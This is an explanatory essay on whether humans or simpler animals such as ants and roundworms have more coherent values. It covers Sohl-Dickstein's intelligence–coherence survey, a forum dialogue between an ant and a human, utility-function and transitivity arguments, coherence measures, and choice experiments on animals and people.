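# Whether humans or simpler animals have more coherent values

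## An ant, a human and the question of whose values are more coherent

An agent here is anything that chooses and acts, such as a person, an ant or a company. Its values are coherent, or consistent, to the degree that its preferences and actions could together serve one set of ends.

People disagree about whether humans or simpler animals have more coherent values. An ant spends its life foraging, carrying and fighting, all of which seems to serve the colony and its queen. A human wants interesting work, a quiet life, children, sleep, money and the good opinion of the neighbours, and often pursues one of these at the expense of another. By that comparison, the ant's values seem more coherent. But a human can also notice that two wants conflict, decide which should give way, hold it back, and even make it impossible to give in later. If coherence means directing one's conduct toward a single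 set of ends, these abilities seem to be a means to it. They can also look like further evidence of incoherence, since an agent whose wants never conflicted would not need them.

### The basic terms

A preference is a ranking of one thing above another. Someone who chooses tea whenever the café has both tea and coffee prefers tea to coffee. Preferences between things or actions, like this one, are first-order preferences.

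A utility function represents many preferences at once by assigning numbers to outcomes so that the agent always chooses the available outcome with the highest number. Suppose a man's lunches score 3 for soup, 2 for a sandwich and 1 for salad. He takes soup when the canteen has it, a sandwich when there is no soup, and salad when nothing else is left. The numbers 30, 20 and 1 would predict the same lunches, because only the order of the numbers matters for simple choices like these. The numbers describe his choices and don't have to exist in his head. If he chooses a sandwich on Thursday when soup is available, after choosing soup over a sandwich earlier in the week, then either he is indifferent between the two or no single fixed set of numbers fits his week.

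A higher-order preference, or meta-preference, is a preference about which preferences to have or act on. The usual example is a smoker who wants a cigarette (a first-order preference) but wishes he didn't want it (a higher-order preference). A meta-goal is a goal about which of one's goals should guide one's actions. A woman who enjoys rich food and also cares about her health has a meta-goal if she decides to put her health first when choosing what to eat.

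Suppression and precommitment are both ways of not acting on a desire. A dieter who sits across from a slice of cake without eating it is suppressing her desire, because she could still eat the cake at any moment. If she asks a colleague to take the cake away before she gets hungry, she is precommitting, because she removes an option she would otherwise have later. Precommitment can also leave the option in place but make it less attractive. A man who tells all his friends that he will run a marathon in the spring can still stay in bed, but he would be somewhat embarrassed.

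A sub-goal is a goal that an agent pursues in some circumstances and that may serve or conflict with a wider goal. Someone who wants to do well at work may have the sub-goals of catching the early train and eating a proper breakfast. Both serve the wider goal, but they conflict on a morning when there isn't time for both. An overall objective is a single goal or ranking that would explain all of an agent's sub-goals and the trade-offs between them, including when this person would skip breakfast and when they would miss the train.

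### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In March 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an essay that reports a small survey on how intelligence relates to coherence. He designed the survey to test the assumption that a machine far more intelligent than any human would also pursue one well-defined goal far more single-mindedly than any human does. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) sets out a related idea, that advanced AI will tend to act consistently to make certain favoured outcomes more likely.

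Sohl-Dickstein suspected instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. One reason was the example of humans, who are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet but, in his view, have shifting, conflicting goals and end up sabotaging themselves. His more general reason was that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint on behaviour, which he expected to become harder to satisfy as a system grows more intelligent and therefore more complex.

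Neither intelligence nor coherence has an agreed measure that would cover an ant and a government alike, so he collected human judgements. Fourteen scientists took part. All of them held a doctorate or were working towards one, and all had done research in neuroscience, in machine learning or, most commonly, in both. Four of them drew up lists of things to rank: one listed non-human organisms, another well-known people, another human institutions such as companies and governments, and the last listed machine learning models. Together the lists held 60 entities. Five scientists sorted all 60 by intelligence and six sorted them by coherence. (One person both listed the organisms and ranked by intelligence, which is why the total is fourteen and not fifteen.)

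To limit bias, he did not tell participants his hypothesis, and he gave each of them the entities in a random starting order. Each participant ranked only one attribute, so the task did not prompt them to think about how the two should relate. He told the intelligence group to rank capability and to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively an entity uses it, so a brilliant person who makes no use of their abilities could still rank high.

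The coherence group received one question in three wordings. The first asked how well an entity's behaviour can "be explained as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function". The second asked how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and the third asked to what degree the entity is free of behaviour that undermines itself. Sohl-Dickstein meant the repetition to reduce ambiguity, but it may have increased it, because the same entity can score differently on different wordings. For example, an insect that follows one fixed routine scores well on the first wording but badly on the third if the routine wastes half its energy.

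He then averaged each entity's position across the raters. Among living creatures, those that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. He found the same negative relation among human organisations and among machine learning models when he plotted each group separately. Because these are averages of rank orders, they can place an ant above a human but don't show how large the gap is. The survey is also of little use for comparing one person with another, because the scientist who listed the humans felt uncomfortable naming anybody whom people regard as unusually stupid, and the names ran only from about median intelligence upwards.

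Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. His sample was small, and its members had similar backgrounds and all knew him personally. A more serious problem was that raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely in how they ranked coherence. Despite this disagreement, the negative relation between intelligence and coherence was larger than the error bars on the averages. The disagreement still made him suspicious of what the question had measured, since raters may have understood it differently. He thought any larger study should deliberately vary the definition of coherence to see how the result changes.

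He also raised the possibility that the raters misread clever animals. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because people understand fewer of its actions and can easily take a purposeful action for an aimless one. If this happened, the survey measured how easily scientists can understand each creature's behavior, and the slope for living things would appear even if intelligence made no difference to coherence. The data do not rule this out. Replacing opinion with measurement would help, and he sketched some candidate measures, though he thought finding good ones would be a major research task.

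Two more of his reservations concern humans. First, the trend might break at some level of intelligence, because a sufficiently intelligent entity could examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent. He wondered whether humans do something like this when they found organisations with a mission. Second, an entity might become less coherent and more effective at the same time. His rough formula for how much capability an entity applies to an objective multiplies its total capability by the fraction that it applies coherently. To use invented numbers, a creature with a capability of 10 that applies nine tenths of it coherently applies 9, while a creature with a capability of 100 that applies only a third applies about 33. Human success at building roads and curing diseases is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that human values are coherent.

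In a discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on the internet forum LessWrong, one commenter thought it absurd to ask people whether ants or sloths are more consistent agents. The commenter also doubted that the variety of environments a creature lives in could explain differences in coherence, since amoebae live everywhere that humans do and ants live in a far wider range of places than sloths.

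### The ant and the human in dialogue

The survey also came up in a separate LessWrong thread, where it prompted the most direct statement of the dispute over ants and humans. A user called DragonGod began the thread, which the forum's index of posts on *Coherence Arguments* dates to 11 April 2023, by asking whether "strong coherence", roughly meaning conduct that maximises a single fixed utility function, is anti-natural. One participant replied that humans, though not perfectly coherent, are more coherent than other animals. When DragonGod asked why, the participant admitted that this was an intuition and suggested that humans have more of a conscious control loop with power over their separate drives. Another reader cited the survey in support of the opposite view, and the participant answered with an invented conversation between a single ant, which the raters had placed near the coherent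 end, and a human, whom they had placed near the incoherent end.

The ant and the human discuss the three wordings of the coherence question in turn. On the first, the ant claims to have a simple and clear utility function, which is to feed the queen. The human objects that the ant would stop feeding her as soon as somebody moved it elsewhere, so it has a set of learned habits and no real aim. The ant complains that this confuses coherence with power, because a stronger ant would be very good at feeding the queen. The human doubts this, since a magically enlarged ant might only lay more trails and tap more antennae, whereas a human can take up a new goal, even one that goes against human nature, and find ways to reach it. The human thinks the ant is instead confusing coherence with simplicity.

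The second wording, about a self-consistent set of goals, brings out the argument on which most of the dispute turns. It has four moves:

1. The human admits to experiencing many separate values and to being unable to state one goal that they all serve. Yet the human can suppress any of these values for the sake of the whole, and can even suppress all of them at once. So there must be some one consistent thing that the human values, even if the human cannot describe it.
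2. The ant answers that this proves something much less flattering. The human has many inconsistent goals, and has inconsistent meta-goals on top of them.
3. The human tells the ant to look at behaviour, and at how often people reach the goals they set themselves. Public precommitments are few, but they give clear evidence that a person can ignore a great many immediate desires for the sake of something else. They therefore count as evidence that the human mind does this in general, even though nobody can name a single goal behind everything a person does.
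4. The ant replies that the same reasoning works for ants. It tries to avoid death in general, yet it will die for the queen. Its sub-goals conflict while its overall goal is perfectly clear, and it has the further advantage of being able to name that goal.

The human replies that this clarity belongs to a character in a dialogue, whose lines a human wrote. A real ant probably has a more complicated goal than "feed the queen" and could not reflect on all of it. The ant takes this as a concession, since even a real ant's goal would be simpler than the human's. The human still claims to be more complex but no less consistent.

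In the third wording, the discussion turns to waste. The human points out that ants spend much of their time wandering almost at random and touching one another to pass on information, and that they cannot invent a better method. The ant blames its body. It says that its mind is perfect and that the human mind undermines itself, most plainly by suppressing its own goals. The human replies that the ant has just claimed to do the same. By this stage, suppression and the ant's sacrifice have each been used as evidence for both conclusions, which leaves open whether conflicting sub-goals can serve one overall objective.

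Outside the dialogue, its author said the comparison depends on two points. Humans reflect on themselves but do not perceive an ant as ants do, so they know far more about conflicts among human values than about conflicts among an ant's. Human values are also more complex, and human intelligence permits more complicated ways of acting on them. The author suspected that the raters took the question to be about simple behaviour and simply stated goals, which would favour the ant.

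But the author did not conclude that the human was more coherent. The author admitted to being unable to clearly separate complexity, coherence and intelligence, and to not knowing what allowance to make for an agent with more complex values, more available actions or more complicated plans. For example, an animal that deals with three kinds of outcome has three pairs to rank, while a person who deals with a hundred has 4,950. Suppose each ranks exactly one pair in a way that clashes with the rest. They are equally coherent by number of clashes, but the person is far more coherent by proportion. The author had no rule for choosing between these measures, and said that a report from the future announcing that science had settled the matter, in favour of either the ant or the human, would not help much in knowing what to think.

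## What it means for an agent's values to be coherent

Whether the ant or the human ranks as more coherent depends on the measure. Four measures come up in the dispute: how well a single utility function fits an agent's choices, what share of its resources goes to survival and reproduction, how reliably it reaches the same end when circumstances change, and how much its errors vary from one attempt to the next. The difference in rankings may be why the scientists in the 2023 survey disagreed so much about coherence.

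### Fit to a single utility function

The strictest standard is strong coherence, the subject of the LessWrong thread with the ant and the human. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (DragonGod, 2023) defines an agent as strongly coherent if one can predict its decisions well by assuming that it always takes the action with the highest expected value under its single utility function. An action's expected value is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

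An agent can only meet this standard if its preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Suppose instead that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. A's number would then be higher than itself, which is impossible. The reverse also holds for any finite list of options. If an agent prefers one option in every pair and these preferences are transitive, a utility function always exists, because one can simply give each option the number of other options that it beats. (Choices between gambles need some further rules.)

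Intransitive preferences don't have to come from carelessness. Suppose a cyclist compares three bicycles and prefers whichever of two is better in more respects:

| Bicycle | Lightness | Comfort | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | best | middle | worst |
| Blue | middle | worst | best |
| Green | worst | best | middle |

Suppose a woman is choosing between a red, a blue and a green vehicle. She prefers red to blue because red is lighter and more comfortable. She prefers blue to green because blue is lighter and has better brakes. But she prefers green to red because green has better brakes and is more comfortable.

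Suppose a cyclist prefers a blue bicycle to a green one, a red one to a blue one, and a green one to a red one, and will pay £10 to swap any bicycle for one she prefers. If she starts with the green bicycle, a dealer can swap it for the blue one, then the red one, then the green one again. She now has the bicycle she started with and £30 less, and the dealer can offer her the same three swaps again. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. It is the usual argument that preferences should be transitive, since the cyclist loses money she values and gets nothing for it, even by her own standards.

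The argument assumes that she considers each swap separately and doesn't learn from the last round. If she looks ahead, she may refuse the first swap and keep her money, though her preferences among the bicycles still form a cycle. So an agent that never loses anything this way may still have intransitive preferences. An ant doesn't trade with a dealer, but it could waste energy in a similar way if it kept leaving each of three feeding places for the next.

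The ant does well on this measure if the list of outcomes is short. If the only outcomes are that food reaches the queen or that it doesn't, there is only one pair to rank, so the ant's preferences can't be intransitive. A human who ranks jobs, friendships, holidays and moral causes has many more chances to be intransitive. DragonGod doubts that either humans or other animals fit the strict standard. In DragonGod's view, their values are context-dependent influences on decisions, and people and other mammals value things like play, friendship and love for their own sake. If so, the ant and the human both fail the standard and can only be compared by how far they fall short of it.

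### Why some utility function fits any behaviour

The cyclist's preferences look inconsistent only because the table lists three outcomes. Somebody defending her could list six, by treating having the green bicycle after turning down the red one as a different outcome from having it after turning down the blue one. Then no outcome appears in more than one of her choices, so her choices can't conflict. If the three outcomes she chose each have a utility of 1 and the three she rejected each have a utility of 0, she has maximised her utility every time.

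An agent's whole life can also be described as perfectly maximising a utility function, one that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of movements the agent made and 0 to every other sequence. This works whatever the agent did, and it works for a falling leaf too. A commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* made a related point by imagining two agents. One follows a rule that tells it to maximise expected utility. The other maximises utility, but its utility is the score that an all-seeing observer would give it for obeying certain rules. Both agents can be described as following rules and as maximising utility, so it means little to say that an agent maximises some utility function.

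The claim that an agent's values are coherent only has content if somebody decides, before looking at the agent's choices, which outcomes count as the same. Then its choices on Monday limit what it can do on Tuesday without contradicting itself. Deciding what counts as the same takes judgement, because it is sometimes reasonable to distinguish outcomes more finely. A guest may take an apple when there are two in the bowl but not when there is only one, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. An observer who counts both outcomes as "getting an apple" will wrongly call her inconsistent.

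Researchers who study animals have the same difficulty. Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, reports that some have explained apparently inconsistent choices by redescribing the animal's problem or changing the utility function. Any one of these changes may be correct, but he warns that the explanations start to look ad hoc if researchers make a change whenever they need one. A reasonable safeguard is to allow a distinction only if there is separate evidence that the agent notices it and cares about it. Such evidence is easier to get from the guest, who can explain her manners, than from an ant, so an observer may excuse more of the human's apparent inconsistencies than of the ant's.

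### The share of resources spent on survival and reproduction

Sohl-Dickstein suggested a way to measure the incoherence of living things without a list of their preferences. A researcher would choose a resource that limits the creature's life, such as time, food, water or sunlight, and estimate the fraction that goes to activities with no direct link to survival or reproduction. A larger fraction means more incoherence. For an organisation, the resource might be money or staff, and the researcher would estimate the fraction that doesn't serve the organisation's mission.

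To use invented numbers, an ant that is active for ten hours and spends nine of them finding food and tending the nest has an incoherence of 0.1. A woman who is awake for sixteen hours and spends six of them on a novel, a football match and an argument about politics has an incoherence of 0.375, so by this measure she is much less coherent than the ant.

Even the ant's score depends on what counts as reproduction. Worker ants in most species leave reproduction to the queen, so feeding her young contributes to it only if the offspring of relatives count. If they do, most of a worker's day goes to reproduction. Sohl-Dickstein anticipated choices like this and did not know whether to count sexual display as reproduction, play as a contribution to survival, or fundraising as part of a charity's mission.

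A more basic problem is that the researcher chooses the creature's goal before looking at what it does. Consider a violinist who has no children, practises for nine hours a day, and arranges her friendships, meals and sleep around the violin. Few people have more unified values, but if the chosen goal were reproduction, she would score as badly as a childless person who spends the same nine hours on whatever comes to mind. If the researcher had chosen violin playing, she would be near the top and every ant would be at the bottom. The ant and human dialogue objects that the measure leaves no room to ask what the creature is actually pursuing.

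This measure can also miss obvious self-sabotage. A farmer who builds a fence every morning to protect his crops and breaks it up for firewood every afternoon spends the whole day on survival, so his incoherence is zero by this measure.

Natural selection explains why a fox likes food and sex, but it doesn't make reproduction something the fox is trying to achieve. So the fact that natural selection shaped every living thing doesn't make survival and reproduction the natural goals to choose. DragonGod says the same about friendship and love, which probably helped the ancestors of humans to have surviving offspring but which people now value whether or not they have that effect.

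### Reaching the same end by different paths

For machine learning models, Sohl-Dickstein proposed a different measure: how well a model's performance holds up when the task changes slightly. According to the dialogue, humans would probably do best among living things on this measure because they adapt so well. The dialogue also distinguishes a goal from a mere behaviour on the grounds that many different paths lead to a goal. In this sense, a coherent agent changes what it does to get what it prefers, rather than just carrying out a fixed plan.

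One could measure the coherence of an agent's values by picking a result it usually brings about, changing the circumstances in ways that leave the result possible, and recording the fraction of changes after which the agent still succeeds. Suppose a commuter takes the train to work. If the line closes, she takes a bus, and if the buses stop too, she borrows a bicycle or asks a neighbour for a lift. If she gets to work after nine out of ten such changes, she scores 0.9. An ant carrying food home may walk around a twig on its trail but wander aimlessly if someone puts it down in the next garden. If it gets home after three out of ten changes, it scores 0.3.

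A researcher who uses this measure doesn't have to assume what the agent's goal is. If the commuter keeps changing her route but always ends up at the office, getting to the office is probably what she wants. If she always takes the train, even on days when the office is closed, she may just like trains.

But the measure mixes coherence with ability, as the ant in the dialogue complained. One could correct for this by counting only the obstacles an agent can notice and overcome, but when an ant fails, it is often hard to tell whether it lacked the ability or never had the goal.

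The measure also covers only one pursuit at a time. A man who finds ingenious ways to save money all week and to gamble it away at the weekend would score well on both pursuits, even though each undoes the other. Human resourcefulness is therefore good evidence that humans have goals, but much weaker evidence that those goals are compatible.

### Consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, measured something narrower in AI models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into squared bias, which reflects how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which reflects how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A clock that is always ten minutes fast scores 0, while one that is randomly ten minutes fast or slow scores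 1. Their most consistent finding was that errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that by this definition a rock is extremely coherent, and so is a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. A model that is almost always right can also count as very incoherent if its few small errors are random. One commenter answered that the paper is about highly capable systems, so it hardly matters how it would classify a rock. Another pointed out that the best way to play some games is to choose at random, which would count as incoherent however well the player did. A reply on behalf of the team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. An ant that repeats one routine might well score as more coherent than a human,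 but somebody would first have to decide what the correct behaviour is, since bias is undefined without a target.

### Psychological, economic and biological rationality

Animal researchers have had similar trouble with the word "rational", which, as Bateson (2010) notes, people have used both for the way an animal chooses and for the outcome of the choice. In 2006 the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik proposed separating three meanings, which Zilhão later used to sort out the debate over human rationality:

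- Psychological rationality means having an organised network of beliefs and desires.
- Economic rationality means choosing consistently, in a way that maximises the agent's own expected utility. It is the same as economic consistency and doesn't depend on what goes on in the agent's mind.
- Biological rationality means maximising fitness, or more precisely inclusive fitness, which is the success of an agent's genes compared with rival genes, including the copies that its relatives carry. A sterile worker ant can be biologically rational because it helps its relatives to reproduce.

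An agent can be rational in any one of these senses without being rational in the others. The cyclist had beliefs about the bicycles, wanted a good one and had a reason for every swap, but her choices were still economically inconsistent. An insect that always moves towards the brighter of two lights chooses consistently, and we don't need to assume that it has beliefs about light. A collector who always prefers another stamp to another meal is also consistent, but will soon starve. A monk may reason carefully from his beliefs and decide not to have children, while a tapeworm produces many offspring, presumably without having any beliefs.

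The hardest question is whether biological rationality implies economic rationality. In one sense, an animal that always maximises its inclusive fitness is economically rational, because "a consistent maximizer of anything is, by definition, E-rational" (E for economic), as Kacelnik wrote in a line that Zilhão quotes. But a researcher can't work out from this definition which particular choices should be consistent with one another.

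Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, comment on work in which Kacelnik and two colleagues showed how an animal's choices can look inconsistent even when they serve it well. Some animals sensibly try poorer sources of food to find out whether anything has changed. For example, a bird might usually prefer a rich bush to an average one and the average one to a poor one, but, given only the rich and poor bushes, visit the poor one to see whether new berries have grown. Somebody who records only how much the bird eats will see intransitive preferences. Over a whole season, though, the bird may eat more than one that never checks.

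The bird's choices become consistent again if we count information as part of what it gets from a visit. That seems fair here, because the information is useful to the bird. But this kind of redescription can make any behaviour look consistent, so it needs separate evidence, such as whether the bird stops checking when the bushes never change. Zilhão concludes that biological and economic rationality will clearly agree only in limited circumstances, where an individual's expected utility is an accurate proxy for its inclusive fitness.

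Biological rationality is also hard to test by itself. Zilhão explains that, in practice, researchers observe which of several strategies an animal prefers. With suitable assumptions, almost any of those strategies could count as the one that maximises fitness. If researchers conclude that the preferred strategy is the best one because the animal chose it, their argument is circular.

Zilhão uses these distinctions against the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who argued in 2013 that humans are sometimes less rational than other animals because human minds are more complex. As Zilhão reconstructs the argument, natural selection makes creatures biologically rational, and this easily leads to economic rationality in animals with simple minds in simple worlds, but not in humans, whose minds are more complex. Zilhão replies that biological rationality doesn't reliably lead to economic rationality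 in animals either, so there is no special human failure to explain. His reply undermines Stanovich's reason for expecting animals to be consistent, but only experiments could show whether animals and humans are equally consistent. Animals might still find consistency easy because they have fewer things to rank.

### Allowing for the number of options

Suppose an agent has no preferences and tosses a coin whenever it has to choose between two options. With n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each pair can go either way, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of choice. A pattern is transitive only if it matches some ranking of the options from best to worst, and there are n! such rankings (n! means n × (n−1) × … × 1). The chance that the agent's choices are transitive is therefore n! divided by 2^(n(n−1)/2).

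| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

An agent with only two options can't violate transitivity, and an agent that chooses at random between each pair of three options will usually satisfy it. If an ant makes transitive choices among three kinds of food and a human makes transitive choices among ten kinds of holiday, only the human's choices are good evidence of consistent preferences.

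Economists have the same problem when they test whether shoppers are consistent. If a shopper's income rises while prices stay the same, nothing she buys can break the rules of consistent choice, because she could never have afforded her later purchases earlier, so passing the test is no evidence that she is consistent. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power as the probability that an imaginary shopper who spends her money at random would fail it. By the same reasoning, a test of all the pairs among three options has a power of 25%, and one with five options has a power of about 88%.

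In 1991, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a way to correct for this. His measure of predictive success is the share of subjects who behave as a theory predicts minus the share of all possible behaviour that the theory allows. A score of 0 is no better than chance. Suppose 90% of ants pass a test with three options and 60% of humans pass a test with five. The ants score 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, and the humans score 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48. The humans do much better compared with chance, even though they pass less often.

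A comparison with chance also helps with the earlier example of an animal that ranks three outcomes and a person who ranks a hundred, each with one pair out of place. If a coin decides every choice, any three options form a cycle with probability 1/4. The animal has only one group of three, so chance would give it an average of 0.25 cycles, and it has 1. The person has 161,700 groups of three, so chance would give about 40,000 cycles. If the person's only mistake is to prefer the worst outcome to the best, they have 98 cycles, one for each outcome in between. The person then has far more cycles than the animal but far fewer than chance would give, while the animal has more than chance would give on average.

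This corrects for the number of options but not for how complex an agent's values are. An ant that always goes to the sweeter of two drops could rank a hundred drops without a cycle, because it compares them by only one quality. The cyclist's preferences formed a cycle with only three bicycles, because she was weighing three qualities at once. A fair comparison might have to give her credit for attempting something harder, and neither Bronars nor Selten gives a way to do that. Their methods also need somebody to decide in advance which outcomes count as the same, and they don't allow for longer plans or a wider choice of actions, which are both concerns in the dialogue.

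A commenter on RobertM's post suggested that two kinds of coherence might need separate names. Relative coherence would be how well an agent arranges its activities compared with what it could achieve by small rearrangements. Absolute coherence would be its ability to make many things work together at all. For example, the commenter wrote that as an infant they had about five possible actions and used them well to get food and sleep, while as an adult they can do far more but waste far more opportunities. The infant may have more relative coherence than the adult but less absolute coherence, and the same could be true of an ant compared with a human.

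## How consistent animals and humans are in choice experiments

If simpler animals have more consistent values, the effect should show up in an animal like *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with only 302 neurons. Two teams have tested whether this worm's choices are consistent. One found no contradictions, while the other found that the worm's preferences formed a cycle, like the cyclist's preferences among bicycles.

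### Worms choosing between two foods

*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) uses the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), a rule that economists normally apply to shoppers. A shopper who always prefers more of a good to less obeys GARP exactly when some utility function fits all her purchases.

A shopper with $8 to spend on apples and oranges can illustrate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). On Monday, apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped. She buys 2 apples and 3 oranges on Monday, and 3 apples and 2 oranges on Tuesday. Tuesday's basket would have cost only $7 on Monday, so she could have bought it and an extra apple. Since she didn't, she must prefer Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would have cost only $7 on Tuesday, so by the same reasoning she must prefer Tuesday's.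 Her choices violate GARP, and no utility function can rank each basket above the other. GARP also rules out longer loops, in which she prefers one basket to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

Economists often use Sydney Afriat's index to measure how serious such contradictions are. One version is the smallest share of every budget that one has to disregard before the contradictions disappear. This shopper's share is 12.5%, because each day she spent $8 and passed up a basket that cost $7.

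To run a similar test on worms, Katzen and colleagues held each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of bacteria, with its head free to swing between them. The streams carried different bacteria, and worms grow faster on one kind. A worm eats by contracting its throat, and the team treated these contractions as money. Each contraction takes in about the same volume of liquid, so halving the density of bacteria in a stream doubles the number of contractions a worm needs to eat the same number of bacteria. The team could therefore raise the price of a food by diluting it.

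The researchers tested 203 worms under seven conditions, which varied how many contractions a worm needed to eat a given amount of each food. Each worm fed for 12 minutes under only one condition, so that it wouldn't fill up and change its preferences. The worms ate more of the better food when both took the same number of contractions, but used most of their contractions on the other food when the better one took enough extra. The researchers averaged the worms' choices in each condition and found no violations of GARP, whether or not the worms had eaten both foods before.

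This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team estimated that worms dividing their contractions at random would have passed 87% of the time. Random choosers would pass a harder test, with eleven price combinations, only 6% of the time. The team didn't run that test on worms, but used a curve fitted to the real choices to predict that they would have at least a 98% chance of passing. Each worm made only one choice, so the results show consistency only in the worms' average choices, and the team couldn't check whether any single worm contradicted itself.

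A test with only two foods is also easy to pass. An animal that shifts towards whichever food has become relatively cheaper can't break GARP, however many price combinations it faces. The shopper broke it because she bought more oranges relative to apples on the day oranges were expensive. A worm can avoid her mistake by keeping its head a little longer in whichever stream has become relatively richer in food.

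### A cycle among three smells

Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, gave the same species many more options. They put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with a different option on each side, and later counted how many had gone each way. The options were various doses of seven attractive chemicals, plus a plain liquid, which made 28 options and 378 pairs.

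The worms mostly behaved as if they had a single ranking. In more than 85% of pairs, they preferred the chemical that attracted them more strongly when offered alone. But at certain doses, three smells formed a cycle. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The team repeated these comparisons on 14 different days, so the cycle was not a chance result from a few dishes.

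Such cycles were rare. The 28 options make 3,276 groups of three, but for most of these the data were too noisy to say whether the choices were transitive. The team could classify 243 groups that contained three different types of option, and about 3% of these, or roughly seven, were full cycles. If the worms had chosen at random, about 60 would have been. The 3% depends on which chemicals the team chose and which groups had clear enough data, so it is not an estimate for worms in general.

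A group's choices can also form a cycle when no individual's preferences do. If a third of the worms rank three smells A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Political theorists call this the voting paradox. To check for it, Iwanir and colleagues took the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl and gave them the same choice again. This time most chose diacetyl, so they were probably not a minority with a fixed preference for trimethylthiazole.

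The actual cause seems to be that one smell interferes with another. When the team filled the dish with a faint smell of diacetyl, trimethylthiazole attracted the worms much less, and with a moderate amount of diacetyl it repelled them. A background of trimethylthiazole had no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl. Recordings showed a similar asymmetry in one pair of sensory neurons that helps steer the worms.

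The two studies are compatible, because a worm's preferences can be orderly in most cases and cyclic in a few. Katzen and colleagues tested only two foods, and a cycle like this one needs three options. They also averaged over many worms and used a test that is easy to pass. Iwanir and colleagues searched thousands of groups for exceptions, then adjusted the doses to make one exception as clear as possible.

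As with the cyclist's bicycles, one could remove the cycle by counting trimethylthiazole near diacetyl as a different option from trimethylthiazole near isoamyl alcohol. The recordings suggest that the worm's neurons do respond to the difference, but nobody has shown that it affects what the worm gets to eat. Until someone does, it is simpler to say that the worm's senses don't give each smell a fixed value.

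### Options that differ in two ways

Cycles are more likely when options differ in more than one respect, as the bicycles did. In *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017) tested mice with options that differed in only one. Fifteen mice chose among four water dispensers, which gave different amounts of water in one experiment and the same amount with different probabilities in another. The mice's choices were consistent in both. According to Rivalan and colleagues, all but one of the earlier demonstrations of inconsistency in animals had used options that differed in two or more respects.

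The review *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes an experiment in which honeybees chose among artificial flowers that ranged from short ones with weak nectar to tall ones with strong nectar. The bees' preferences were intransitive, as were those of wasps that judged food first by its quantity and later by its location. Even an insect with simple values can therefore be inconsistent if it has two things to weigh and no fixed way of weighing them.

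The best-known human cycles have the same source. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky gave students choices between pairs of these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed students five gambles, A to E, with each chance of winning drawn as the shaded part of a disc, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to win. He therefore expected students to choose the larger prize, preferring A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. The difference in odds between A and E was much easier to see, so he expected them to prefer E to A, which would complete a cycle. Most of the eight students in the main experiment showed this pattern when they chose repeatedly between each pair.

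But Tversky had picked these eight from a group of 18 because they had shown signs of intransitivity in an earlier session. His experiment shows that some people have cyclic preferences in a situation designed to produce them, but not how common such people are.

In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober questioned whether even these students had cyclic preferences. A student who faces the same pair 20 times usually doesn't choose the same gamble every time, and Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. If a student has three moods, each with its own transitive ranking, their majority choices can form a cycle, as in the voting paradox, even though their ranking is never cyclic.

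If every choice comes from some transitive ranking, such a cycle can only be so strong. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the proportions of choices that agree with these three statements can't add up to more than 2. Changing moods could explain a student who chooses in line with each statement 60% of the time, for a total of 1.8, but not one who does so 80% of the time, for a total of 2.4. Regenwetter and his colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies of humans and animals, and found that changing but transitive preferences could explain many of them.

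This argument supports transitivity at each moment, but it does little to show that people's values are coherent. A person whose ranking of five gambles keeps changing may reverse on Tuesday a choice they made on Monday. The argument still matters for comparing species, because experiments on animals nearly always count majorities over many choices or many individuals. Showing that animals have cyclic preferences therefore requires a check like the one Iwanir and colleagues made.

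### Decoys, and ants with and without their colony

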